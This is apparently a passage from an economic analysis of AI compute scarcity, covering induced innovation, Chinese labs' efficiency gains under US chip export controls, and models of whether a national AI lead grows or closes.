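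Economists call the first effect induced innovation, meaning that scarcity of an input directs research towards using less of it. John Hicks proposed it in 1932, writing that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention". *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) collects historical examples, including Robert Allen's argument that high wages in eighteenth-century Britain explain why the spinning jenny spread quickly there but slowly in France and India, where the labour it saved was cheap.

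Scarcity can also discourage invention. If workers are scarce, fewer people can use a new machine and firms earn less from it. Acemoglu shows that scarcity encourages innovation if better technology lowers the value of one more worker, and discourages it if better technology raises that value. In most standard growth models, better technology raises that value. In models like Jones's, scarcity then leaves a country with a lower level of technology.

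For chips, this condition turns out to be the one that governs the rebound effect. Let V(x) be the value a country gets from x units of effective compute, where x = C × A. One more chip is worth

A × V′(x)

where V′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. Better methods raise A, so each chip does more work. They also raise x, and as AI work becomes plentiful each extra unit of it is worth less. The two changes cancel when the price elasticity of demand for AI work, ε, is 1. A shortage of chips therefore strengthens the incentive to find better methods only if ε is below 1. Developers who spend their savings on bigger models behave as if ε were 1 or more, so the condition probably fails at the frontier. It could still hold for simple chatbot questions, which people may not ask much more often when they get cheaper.

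A chip shortage can affect the incentive to innovate, but it also takes away some of the means, since AI researchers test their ideas on chips. By contrast, inventing the spinning jenny did not require a large staff of spinners.

A shortage can also change what researchers work on without making them more productive. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) distinguishes a price effect, which favours innovations that save scarce inputs, from a market-size effect, which favours innovations that use abundant ones. The strength of each effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs. If a laboratory moves half its staff from making models more capable to making them cheaper to run, its running costs will fall faster without the laboratory becoming more inventive.

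### Adding scarcity to the Jones law

To represent induced innovation, a modeller can add the share of research aimed at efficiency, s, to the Jones law:

dA/dt = δ × s × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Suppose a country raises s by η% for each 1% drop in its supply of chips, and uses a fixed fraction of its chips for experiments. The flow of improvements is then proportional to E^(λ−η), so a shortage speeds up innovation if η is greater than λ and slows it if η is smaller.

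The table shows where two countries end up if the follower has a seventh of the leader's chips, with λ at 0.5, β at 1 and no spillovers.

| η | Follower's share s, relative to the leader's | Leader's methods better by | Leader's effective compute greater by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 2.6-fold | 18.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 1.5-fold | 10.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | equal | 7-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.9 times | follower's are 1.5-fold better | 4.7-fold |

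Even in the last row, where scarcity makes the follower more inventive, the follower remains well behind in effective compute. To catch up, it would need an η of 1.5, which means its share of research devoted to efficiency must be 18.5 times the leader's. Since no share can exceed 100%, the leader's share would have to be below about 5%. If the leader's share is 40%, the follower cannot reach even the third row.

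A model could also give the country with fewer chips a higher λ, on the theory that its researchers choose their experiments more carefully. This is risky because the result depends on the units of E. For a country with 100,000 chips for experiments, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the flow of improvements by 78% if E counts single chips, but by 26% if E counts thousands of chips. If E is a fraction of the leader's compute, here a seventh, the same change reduces the flow by 9%. Raising δ, the productivity of research, expresses the same theory without this problem.

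### Did Chinese research change direction?

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked in research papers for a response to these controls. They searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to saving compute, such as "quantization" and "KV cache", and tracked the difference between Chinese and American counts from the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025. Chinese work on compressing models, running them efficiently and fitting them onto small devices rose relative to American work.

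Induced innovation would produce that result, but the evidence for it is weak. Jin and colleagues compare counts rather than shares, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly on every subject. They also count each author separately, so larger teams raise the total. Their data start in 2022, so they show only three quarters of the trend before the controls. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls began and gave researchers everywhere a reason to make large models cheaper.

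### What Chinese laboratories changed

The technical reports of Chinese companies give better evidence of what their engineers achieved, though not of why. Three kinds of saving recur.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. An ordinary model of the same size would need over 30 times as much arithmetic per token, but a smaller ordinary model could perform as well, so the real saving is much smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain in training efficiency at about twofold.

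Attention memory, or the KV cache, stores what a model has computed about earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and fills up a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve. DeepSeek's engineers have worked repeatedly to ease this limit by storing a compressed version of the cache, letting several layers of the network share one copy, and having the model read only the most relevant entries.

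Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its expert parameters in 4 bits, where 8 or 16 used to be normal. This saves memory now, but DeepSeek acknowledges that current chips do the arithmetic no faster than at 8 bits. Future chips could do it about a third more efficiently.

| Model | Compared with | Arithmetic per token | Attention memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
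| V4-Pro | V3.2, at a million tokens | 27% | 10% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| V4-Flash | V3.2, at a million tokens | 10% | 7% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| V4.1-Flash | V4-Flash | – | about 25% | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| V4.1-Flash | V1 | – | 0.23% (a 437-fold cut) | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the newest model needs 890 bytes of attention memory per token, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte. At V1's rate, they would need about 390 gigabytes, roughly the combined memory of five H100s. The new model also activates 8 billion parameters when reading a prompt, half as many as when writing, which suits AI agents that read far more than they write.

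These are mostly savings in running a model on very long texts, so a modeller should not enter them as a 437-fold rise in A. The saving in training was much smaller. By DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as that of V4-Pro, which came out some five months earlier. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. With 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, training V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, while V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24. That 2.2-fold saving is impressive for five months, though DeepSeek credits part of it to better training data.

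Running models more efficiently helps research indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates enormous amounts of text as it practises on problems, so a laboratory that halves the computation needed to generate text can run more experiments on the same chips.

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure is weaker evidence of efficiency than people often assume. The company reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, worth $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the House science committee that this covers only the final run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. If final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the range that Denain and Wu found at three other companies, that compute cost $25 million to $58 million in total.

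### Where "four to seven times" comes from

The boldest estimate of Chinese efficiency comes from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. They estimate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Their analysis has circulated second-hand, in news summaries such as *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls* and in a slightly abridged Chinese translation by Weijin Research, Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), whose title compares China's AI companies to Toyota overtaking Detroit.

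Azhar and Petrovic reason from a lag that is shorter than it should be:

1. The United States has about eight times as much AI compute in use as China, up from three times in 2023.
2. Around half of China's compute serves customers. What remained for training at the end of 2025 was therefore about what American laboratories had in mid-2023.
3. If capability depended on compute alone, Chinese models would be at least two years behind.
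4. The measured lag is three to eight months, so something else must make up the difference.

Their third step holds methods constant, which exaggerates the expected lag. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A follower with equally good methods but a 20-fold shortage of compute, equal to about two and a half years of growth in compute, would then be 16 months behind. An actual lag of eight months corresponds to a 4.6-fold gap in effective compute, which leaves a factor of 4.3 (20 / 4.6) to explain. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shortages.

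| Shortage of training compute | Expected lag with equal methods | Unexplained factor if the lag is 8 months | Unexplained factor if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 16 months | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 14-fold | 14 months | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 8-fold | 11 months | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The factors in the top row come close to Azhar and Petrovic's range, but they depend on the 20-fold shortage. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. If both countries split their chips in the same way, the shortage for training is eightfold and the unexplained factor is only about two. Faster progress in methods also shrinks the unexplained factor. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the factors in the top row fall to 1.9 and 3.5.

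Azhar and Petrovic found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token. These ratios don't measure the difference in efficiency, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it costs to run Opus. They are still some evidence of a difference, since Z.ai reports a gross margin of 50%, which suggests that low Chinese prices are not simply the result of selling at a loss.

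A direct comparison of developers gives no sign of a national advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much each developer gets from its training compute, relative to small developers and after allowing for release date. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage. The paper's coefficients imply about 7 times as much for Alibaba's Qwen models and 23 for 01.AI, another Chinese company, compared with 5 for Meta, 6 for Google and 60 for Microsoft. The high scores tend to belong to developers of small models, and they include any help from a larger "teacher" model. The study leaves out reasoning models and ends before most of the Chinese models discussed here, so it can't rule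 out a more recent advantage. Among the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of compute.

### Other reasons for the short lag

The unexplained factor covers everything outside the chip count, including several things that have nothing to do with scarcity making people inventive.

The most obvious way to keep up with less compute is to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up, and guesses that distillation could narrow the gap several-fold. It finds less reason to expect such companies to out-invent their rivals. A company with small training runs can take more risks on unusual methods, because it loses less when a run fails. But the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

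Chinese laboratories also copy each other. In May 2024, DeepSeek published a compression method that cut attention memory by over 93%. Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group had adopted it within about a year, according to Huxiu. Each company benefits from experiments that the others paid for, and a national total of experimental compute does not capture this benefit. This openness may be partly a response to the chip shortage, but a country with plenty of chips could choose it too.

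The shortage was also milder than one would expect from the dates of the export controls. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek's parent High-Flyer, stockpiled tens of thousands of Nvidia A100s before the restrictions. Nvidia then sold China slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, until the United States banned them too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Epoch AI finds that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, some of them in Malaysia and Singapore. A shortage also does less harm to a company's flagship model than to the rest of its work. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* makes this point by comparing compute to production lines, since a firm with few lines can still build one good product but not many copies.

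The choice of capability tests also introduces error. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was two months behind rather than eight. In the top row of the last table, a two-month lag would raise the unexplained factor from 4.3 to 14, so benchmarks that favor a model can make its developer look much more efficient than it is.

Outsiders also don't know how efficient the leading American models are. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that American laboratories at first used more compute to run an inefficient form of attention, while Chinese ones looked for a form that needed less. That may be right, but it is hard to check because American companies no longer publish their designs. They have good reason to save compute, since they are short of chips themselves and each percentage point saved frees more compute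 at a company with more chips. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that American laboratories and chipmakers are also moving to 4-bit arithmetic, though he thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips. China's AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States. War on the Rocks describes price wars that destroy margins across the industry. A company with little money and many competitors would try to cut costs even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

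Overall, the evidence that Chinese research has changed direction is stronger than the evidence that it has sped up. This suggests setting η above zero in a model, but gives no reason to set it above λ. Researchers at every laboratory Azhar and Petrovic visited said a shortage of compute meant fewer experiments and smaller models.

A comparison within China could narrow the range of possible answers. ByteDance has far more money and compute than its domestic rivals but faces the same export controls and price war. If scarcity makes laboratories efficient, ByteDance should need more compute than DeepSeek to reach the same capability. This is hard to test because ByteDance is the least open of the large Chinese developers.

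### The new rule on rented chips

A better test of whether a shortage makes a country more inventive may be under way. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips have been renting them in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

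Suppose the rule halves a laboratory's experimental compute, and λ is 0.5. At first, its methods improve 29% more slowly if η is zero, 13% more slowly if η is 0.3, and 15% faster if η is 0.7. Some Chinese companies publish their models' active parameters and training tokens, which makes it possible to estimate how much compute each new model needed for its level of capability, and so whether improvement sped up or slowed down.

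Release dates would be a poor measure of inventiveness. Moonshot expects to release major models half as often if it loses its overseas compute, but that could happen just because each training run takes longer on fewer chips, even if its researchers find better methods as quickly as before. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind. A longer lag would not show whether inventiveness had changed, because losing chips directly lowers capability.

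The test will be noisy because differences of 15% to 30% are small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of A. Models trained entirely under the new rule will not appear until 2027. American companies are also trying to block distillation, which could slow Chinese progress for a different reason.

Scarcity has had a clearer effect on China's supply of domestic chips. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023. He expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps to speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Factories remain the bottleneck, because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. They aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. If they succeed, laboratories will regain some of the experimental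 compute they lost to the controls, and outsiders could easily mistake the resulting gains for better methods.

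## When does a national lead grow, and when does it close?

In the spillover equation, da/dt = b − κa, a lead always settles at b/κ. Sytsma's model, written for RAND, an American research organisation, covers a leading and a following bloc as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can, enters their economies. In this model, a lead can also feed its own growth. If it keeps widening by itself, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

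### Three linked gaps

The model follows three log gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The gaps change according to

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

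dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start. They push the gaps apart for 3 to 24 months and then fade.
- λx is the effect of a technology gap on its own growth.
- λz and λh are the same effect for deployment and hardware. Both are always negative, so these gaps tend to close.
- β is learning by doing. Wide use of AI produces data and experience that help to improve it.
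- ρ is the effect of better technology on how widely people use AI.
- τ slows deployment when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware.
- μ is how strongly a lead in income, y, turns into a lead in hardware. If investment responds quickly, y = x + z, or x + h when hardware limits deployment.

The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the model. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else acts on the technology gap, the log gap halves every five years, and λx has the same role as −κ in the spillover equation. If λx is +0.14, the log gap doubles every five years. Doubling the log gap squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years, 16-fold after ten and 256-fold after fifteen.

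The hardware limit compares two gaps, so a worldwide chip shortage that held both blocs back equally would leave z and h unchanged and would not trigger the limit. Sytsma sets the direct links between technology and hardware to zero, because they are hard to separate from the links through deployment and income.

### The condition when hardware is plentiful

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is plentiful, h has no effect on the other two gaps. Suppose that x and z end up growing at the same rate, g. Then

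g × x = λx × x + β × z

g × z = ρ × x + λz × z

Moving the λ terms to the left and multiplying the two equations together gives

(g − λx) × (g − λz) = β × ρ

This equation has two solutions for g, and the larger one determines what happens in the long run. Because β × ρ cannot be negative, the larger solution is at least λx. So if λx is positive, the lead grows, whatever the other parameters are.

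If λx is negative, the lead closes only when

λx × λz > β × ρ

The lead can therefore grow even though the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink on their own. A technology lead of x supports a deployment lead of ρx / |λz|, and that deployment lead supports a technology lead β / |λx| times its own size. One full loop multiplies the original lead by βρ / (λxλz), so the lead grows if this factor is greater than 1.

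For example, let λx and λz both be −0.2, so that either log gap alone would halve every three and a half years. With β and ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 0.25 and the log gap halves every seven years. With β and ρ at 0.3, the multiplier is 2.25 and the log gap doubles every seven years. Sytsma calls this case a development flywheel. The leader learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy its technology, even if the follower copies quickly.

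### The condition when hardware is scarce

When hardware limits deployment, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The loop then passes through money. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The equation for g becomes

(g − λx) × (g − λh − μ) = β × μ

A positive λx again guarantees that the lead grows. If λx is negative, the lead closes when λx + λh + μ is below zero and

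λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

The follower risks falling further behind here if the leader reinvests enough of its extra income (a high μ) and learns enough from the additional deployment (a high β). Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the follower has less money to spend on overcoming the same limit.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. If investment responds quickly, the two equations for g give the following growth rates for the log gaps under each scenario's parameters.

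| Scenario | λx | Growth a year, hardware plentiful | Growth a year, hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.14 | – |

In the first three scenarios, the lead in deployment outgrows the lead in hardware, so the right-hand column applies. In the intelligence explosion, hardware keeps up. The stable gap is stable only because hardware is scarce, which means the log gap takes more than 30 years to halve. With plentiful hardware, the same parameters would make it double about every five years.

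The development flywheel also slows when it reaches the hardware limit. The log gap then doubles every four and a half years instead of every year, and the flywheel depends on reinvested income rather than on deployment alone.

### What the simulations found

Four scenarios cannot show how common each outcome is, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn uniformly at random from ranges of values. There were 500 simulations for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and two speeds of investment.

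| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete (low end), estimates of AI-led research (high end) |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
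| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

A run counts as converging if its parameters make the lead close in the long run. Among the runs that don't converge, Sytsma singles out those in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

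| Head start | Investment | Converging | Diverging, under 100-fold | 100-fold or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the gap larger after 20 years but has no real effect on the share of runs that converge. This follows from the equations, since φ, ξ and ψ do not appear in either condition. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead closes or grows without limit, however large or small the lead is.

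Some leads in the middle category are very small. On average, the leader's income in these runs is only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. These leads count as decisive because the gap is still growing, but few governments would notice the difference between such a lead and a stable one.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove it in two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap by itself because growing deployment soon reaches the hardware limit. With a positive λx, the gap takes a median of about 10 years to appear, though sometimes as little as three, according to Sytsma's summary of the results. Without one, the median is about 14.5 years.

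### Why the shares are not probabilities

Most of the divergence in the tables follows from the range Sytsma chose for λx. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, and under the model's own conditions every positive draw diverges. The four-in-five share of simulations that diverge should therefore not be read as the probability that an AI lead will grow.

The same check works for the remaining draws. The condition for scarce hardware holds for about 53% of draws with a negative λx. Multiplying by 37.5% gives a converging share of 20%, close to the 21% average in the simulations. If hardware is plentiful in every run, the same calculation gives only 5%.

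About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs with a negative λx. A reader who assigns a different probability to a positive λx can use these figures to recalculate the overall probability of a hundredfold gap.

| Probability that λx is positive | Converging | 100-fold or more |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 21% | 51% |
| 30% | 39% | 27% |
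| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% |

Someone who thinks a positive λx is unlikely should therefore expect hundredfold gaps to be rare, even if they accept the rest of the model.

Sytsma chose wide ranges because AGI has no precedent, so nobody has evidence about parameters such as β and ρ, and narrow ranges might have excluded scenarios that turn out to matter. Sytsma wanted to find patterns that hold across many assumptions, and says explicitly that the report is not a forecast. This is a reasonable way to learn what could happen, but a wide range still makes some outcomes more common than others. With β and ρ each between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λx × λz averages only 0.03, so the lead closes in just 14% of those draws if hardware is plentiful. If β and ρ ranged from 0 to 0.2, the figure would be 83%.

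The simulations also draw each parameter independently, but in practice the parameters may move together. For example, if researchers changed jobs freely and companies published their methods, leads in technology and deployment would probably both close faster.

### Where the ceiling of 0.5 comes from

The upper limit on λx deserves a closer look, because it determines how many draws are positive and how fast the worst cases grow. Sytsma starts from software efficiency that doubles every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, suggest "as a ballpark figure" that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Sytsma takes a fourfold speedup, supposes that half of software progress counts towards technology in the broad sense, and assumes that a quarter of the speedup survives as a lasting gap:

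0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This appears to mix up two quantities. The calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens while only the leader has automated its research. That is a constant push, which φ represents. λx is a feedback coefficient, which the model multiplies by the existing gap. It equals the widening speed it produces only when the log gap is exactly 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. A λx of 0.53 widens the log gap by only 0.05 a year when the lead is 10%, but by 2.6 a year when the log gap is 5.

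A constant push of 0.5 a year produces a 148-fold technology gap after ten years. If instead λx is 0.5 and the log gap starts at 0.25, the gap over the same period grows to more than 10^16-fold, even with no contribution from deployment. No economy could produce a gap that large, so the equations must stop applying long before then.

A feedback coefficient can be built from the research loops instead. If the elasticities of the loops add up to T, each country's methods improve at a rate proportional to A^(T − 1). For two countries with the same chips and staff, and a small gap between their methods, this gives

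λx ≈ (growth rate of methods) × (T − 1) − κ

A lead in methods then grows by itself only if T is above 1 and progress is fast enough for the acceleration to outweigh spillovers. If methods improve threefold a year (a growth rate of 1.10 in logarithms) and T is 1.1, the first term is 0.11. With a spillover rate κ of 0.4, λx is −0.29 and the lead shrinks. If automation raises the growth rate to 5.5, about four times the 1.4 above, the first term is 0.55, λx is 0.15 and the lead grows. If κ is 0.8 instead, λx is −0.25 and the lead shrinks even at that faster growth rate.

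Correcting the calculation therefore does not show that 0.5 is too high, and the figure is best read as an assumption. A larger T would push λx above 0.5, and a T below 1 would make λx strongly negative once research was fast. Forethought treats the strength of the loop as a separate question from the initial speedup, and its estimates are consistent with progress either accelerating or fizzling out.

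The range for μ may have a similar problem, which would bias the results the other way. Sytsma bases it on the share of GDP that a country might spend on AI infrastructure, but in the equation μ is the effect of an income gap on the growth of the hardware gap. Suppose two countries spend the same share of income on chips, and their yearly purchases equal half their stock. A country with 1% more income buys 1% more chips, so its stock grows by about half a percentage point more. This makes μ about 0.5, however small the share of GDP, while the highest value in the simulations is 0.1. A higher μ would strengthen the reinvestment loop, so the simulations may understate how often a lead grows without a positive λx.

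### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested whether the follower could have prevented it. The follower acts when the leader's income is five times its own and keeps the policy in place until year 20. It has two packages to choose from:

- Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02.
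- Ecosystem containment limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λz by 0.02.

The weak versions make each of these changes half as large, and the strong versions make each one and a half times as large. The table shows how often each package kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

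| Package | Strength | With a positive λx | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, so the 68% for medium denial has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Those runs also come from the small part of the ranges where reinvestment was strong enough to produce a hundredfold gap.

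The packages' small effect on λx explains much of the first column. Even strong denial lowers λx by just 0.06, while the positive draws go up to 0.5, so it could turn λx negative in at most 12% of that range. The finding that followers can do little about an intelligence explosion therefore depends on assuming that they can barely affect λx. Neither package includes a policy that slows the leader's research directly or greatly increases spillovers, which might do much better.

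Containment does badly for a different reason. When hardware is scarce, ρ and λz both drop out of the condition that decides whether the lead grows, so only the 10% cut in β still affects it. Real restrictions on a rival's foreign sales would also leave it less income to spend on hardware, which would mean a lower μ in this model. Tightening τ, as denial does, never changes whether a lead grows.

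In some of the successes, denial may only have delayed a large lead. In the development flywheel scenario, medium denial cuts the growth rate of the log gap from 0.15 to 0.06 a year, and strong denial cuts it to 0.006. The lead still grows, but more slowly, and a run that ended in year 20 with the gap still below a hundredfold would count as a success.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with a positive λx support acting early, since strong denial succeeds in about 25% of them if the follower starts soon enough, twice the rate at a fivefold gap. The other runs give less support, because strong denial already works in 93% of them at a fivefold gap, so a weaker policy that started earlier could hardly do better.

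In the simulations, the follower's policy costs it nothing and the leader does not retaliate. A country with a fifth of its rival's income might also struggle to restrict that rival's supply chains. With American export controls, the leader restricts the follower, so these results do not measure the effect of those controls.

### When the feedback changes along the way

Sytsma acknowledges that constant coefficients are a simplification. Copying might speed up when the gap is large, because the follower has more to gain from it. If λx fell as the gap grew, the lead would level off at a large but finite size instead of growing forever. For example, if λx started at 0.3 and fell by 0.1 for each unit of log gap, it would reach zero at a log gap of 3. Ignoring deployment, the technology lead would then stop growing at about 20-fold.

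The model has other stated limitations. It omits alliances, sudden breakthroughs and trade between the blocs, and it keeps savings rates constant. It also assumes that AI remains under its owners' control and can replace human labour completely. In an appendix that drops the assumption of complete replacement, a lead can still reinforce itself, but any feedback loop through deployment is weaker while human workers remain important. The results concern income and do not extend to military power.

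Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model in which the feedback does change. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability, F_B, grows through two channels:

dF_B/dt = (own research) + δ × (F − F_B)

Better AI makes research more productive, so that with the same compute, research is ten times as productive at 1 as at 0. The diffusion rate δ works like κ but is measured per month. Gan sets it at 0.106, or about 1.3 a year, which is more than four times the fastest rate at which a technology gap decays in the RAND simulations. The value is illustrative, because Gan chose it and the speed of the follower's own research to reproduce a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and takes a year to catch a leader that stops.

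With these numbers, a lead can shrink at first and grow later. If two countries both have the leader's research capacity and the gap between them is small, diffusion at first outweighs the leader's research advantage, and the gap's effect on its own growth, λx, is −0.08 a month. As research speeds up, λx turns positive after about a year and reaches +0.70 a month at the end of the 18-month climb from 0 to 1. A modeller who measured λx in the first months would conclude that the lead was bound to close.

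Chips also affect how long a lead lasts once the leader stops advancing. The follower needs a year to close a six-month gap because diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first but helps less as it catches up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. If both countries paused capability research but kept adding chips, the capability gap would stay the same, but after two years a follower that resumed research could close it in 5.7 months.

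## What changes when methods, chips and power are linked directly?

Sytsma's model does not link methods and chips directly, and Clancy and Naugle hold methods fixed. The small two-country model below links methods, chips and power directly. Its numbers are round values that illustrate how the links work, not estimates.

### Two equations

Let a be the log gap in methods, h the log gap in chips owned, and u the log gap in usable compute, meaning chips with the power to run them. They change according to

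da/dt = −κa + γu

dh/dt = −δh + ωa

| Coefficient | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Closes the gap in methods | 0.8 |
| γ | Turns a lead in usable compute into faster innovation | 0.3 |
| δ | Closes the gap in chips | 0.25 |
| ω | Turns a lead in methods into more chips | 0.4 |

Diminishing returns account for 0.2 of κ and spillovers for the other 0.6. The symbol ω stands for the extra revenue and better chip designs that better methods bring.

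The δ of 0.25 is within Sytsma's range for hardware, which is based on build times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. The values of κ and ω are above Sytsma's ranges. The comparison for ω uses the response of hardware to income, which is its nearest equivalent.

If both countries have ample power, u equals h. When the two gaps change at the same rate, g, the equations combine into

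(g + κ)(g + δ) = γω

By the same reasoning as in Sytsma's model, the gap closes only if κδ is greater than γω.

### Ample power, with strong and weak spillovers

With the values in the table, κδ (0.20) is greater than γω (0.12), so the gap closes, but slowly. On its own, the gap in methods would halve in about ten months and the gap in chips in 2.8 years. When each gap helps sustain the other, the slower-closing part of the combined gap takes about 8.4 years to halve.

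If secrecy and a crackdown on distillation cut spillovers from 0.6 to 0.2, κ falls to 0.4. Then κδ is 0.10, which is less than γω (still 0.12), so the gap grows, doubling in about 24 years. In the next table, the leader starts with seven times the follower's chips and methods 2.1 times as good.

| Years | Chips, spillovers 0.6 | Methods, spillovers 0.6 | Chips, spillovers 0.2 | Methods, spillovers 0.2 |
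|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 7.0-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 10 | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 8.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 20 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 17.6-fold | 7.4-fold |

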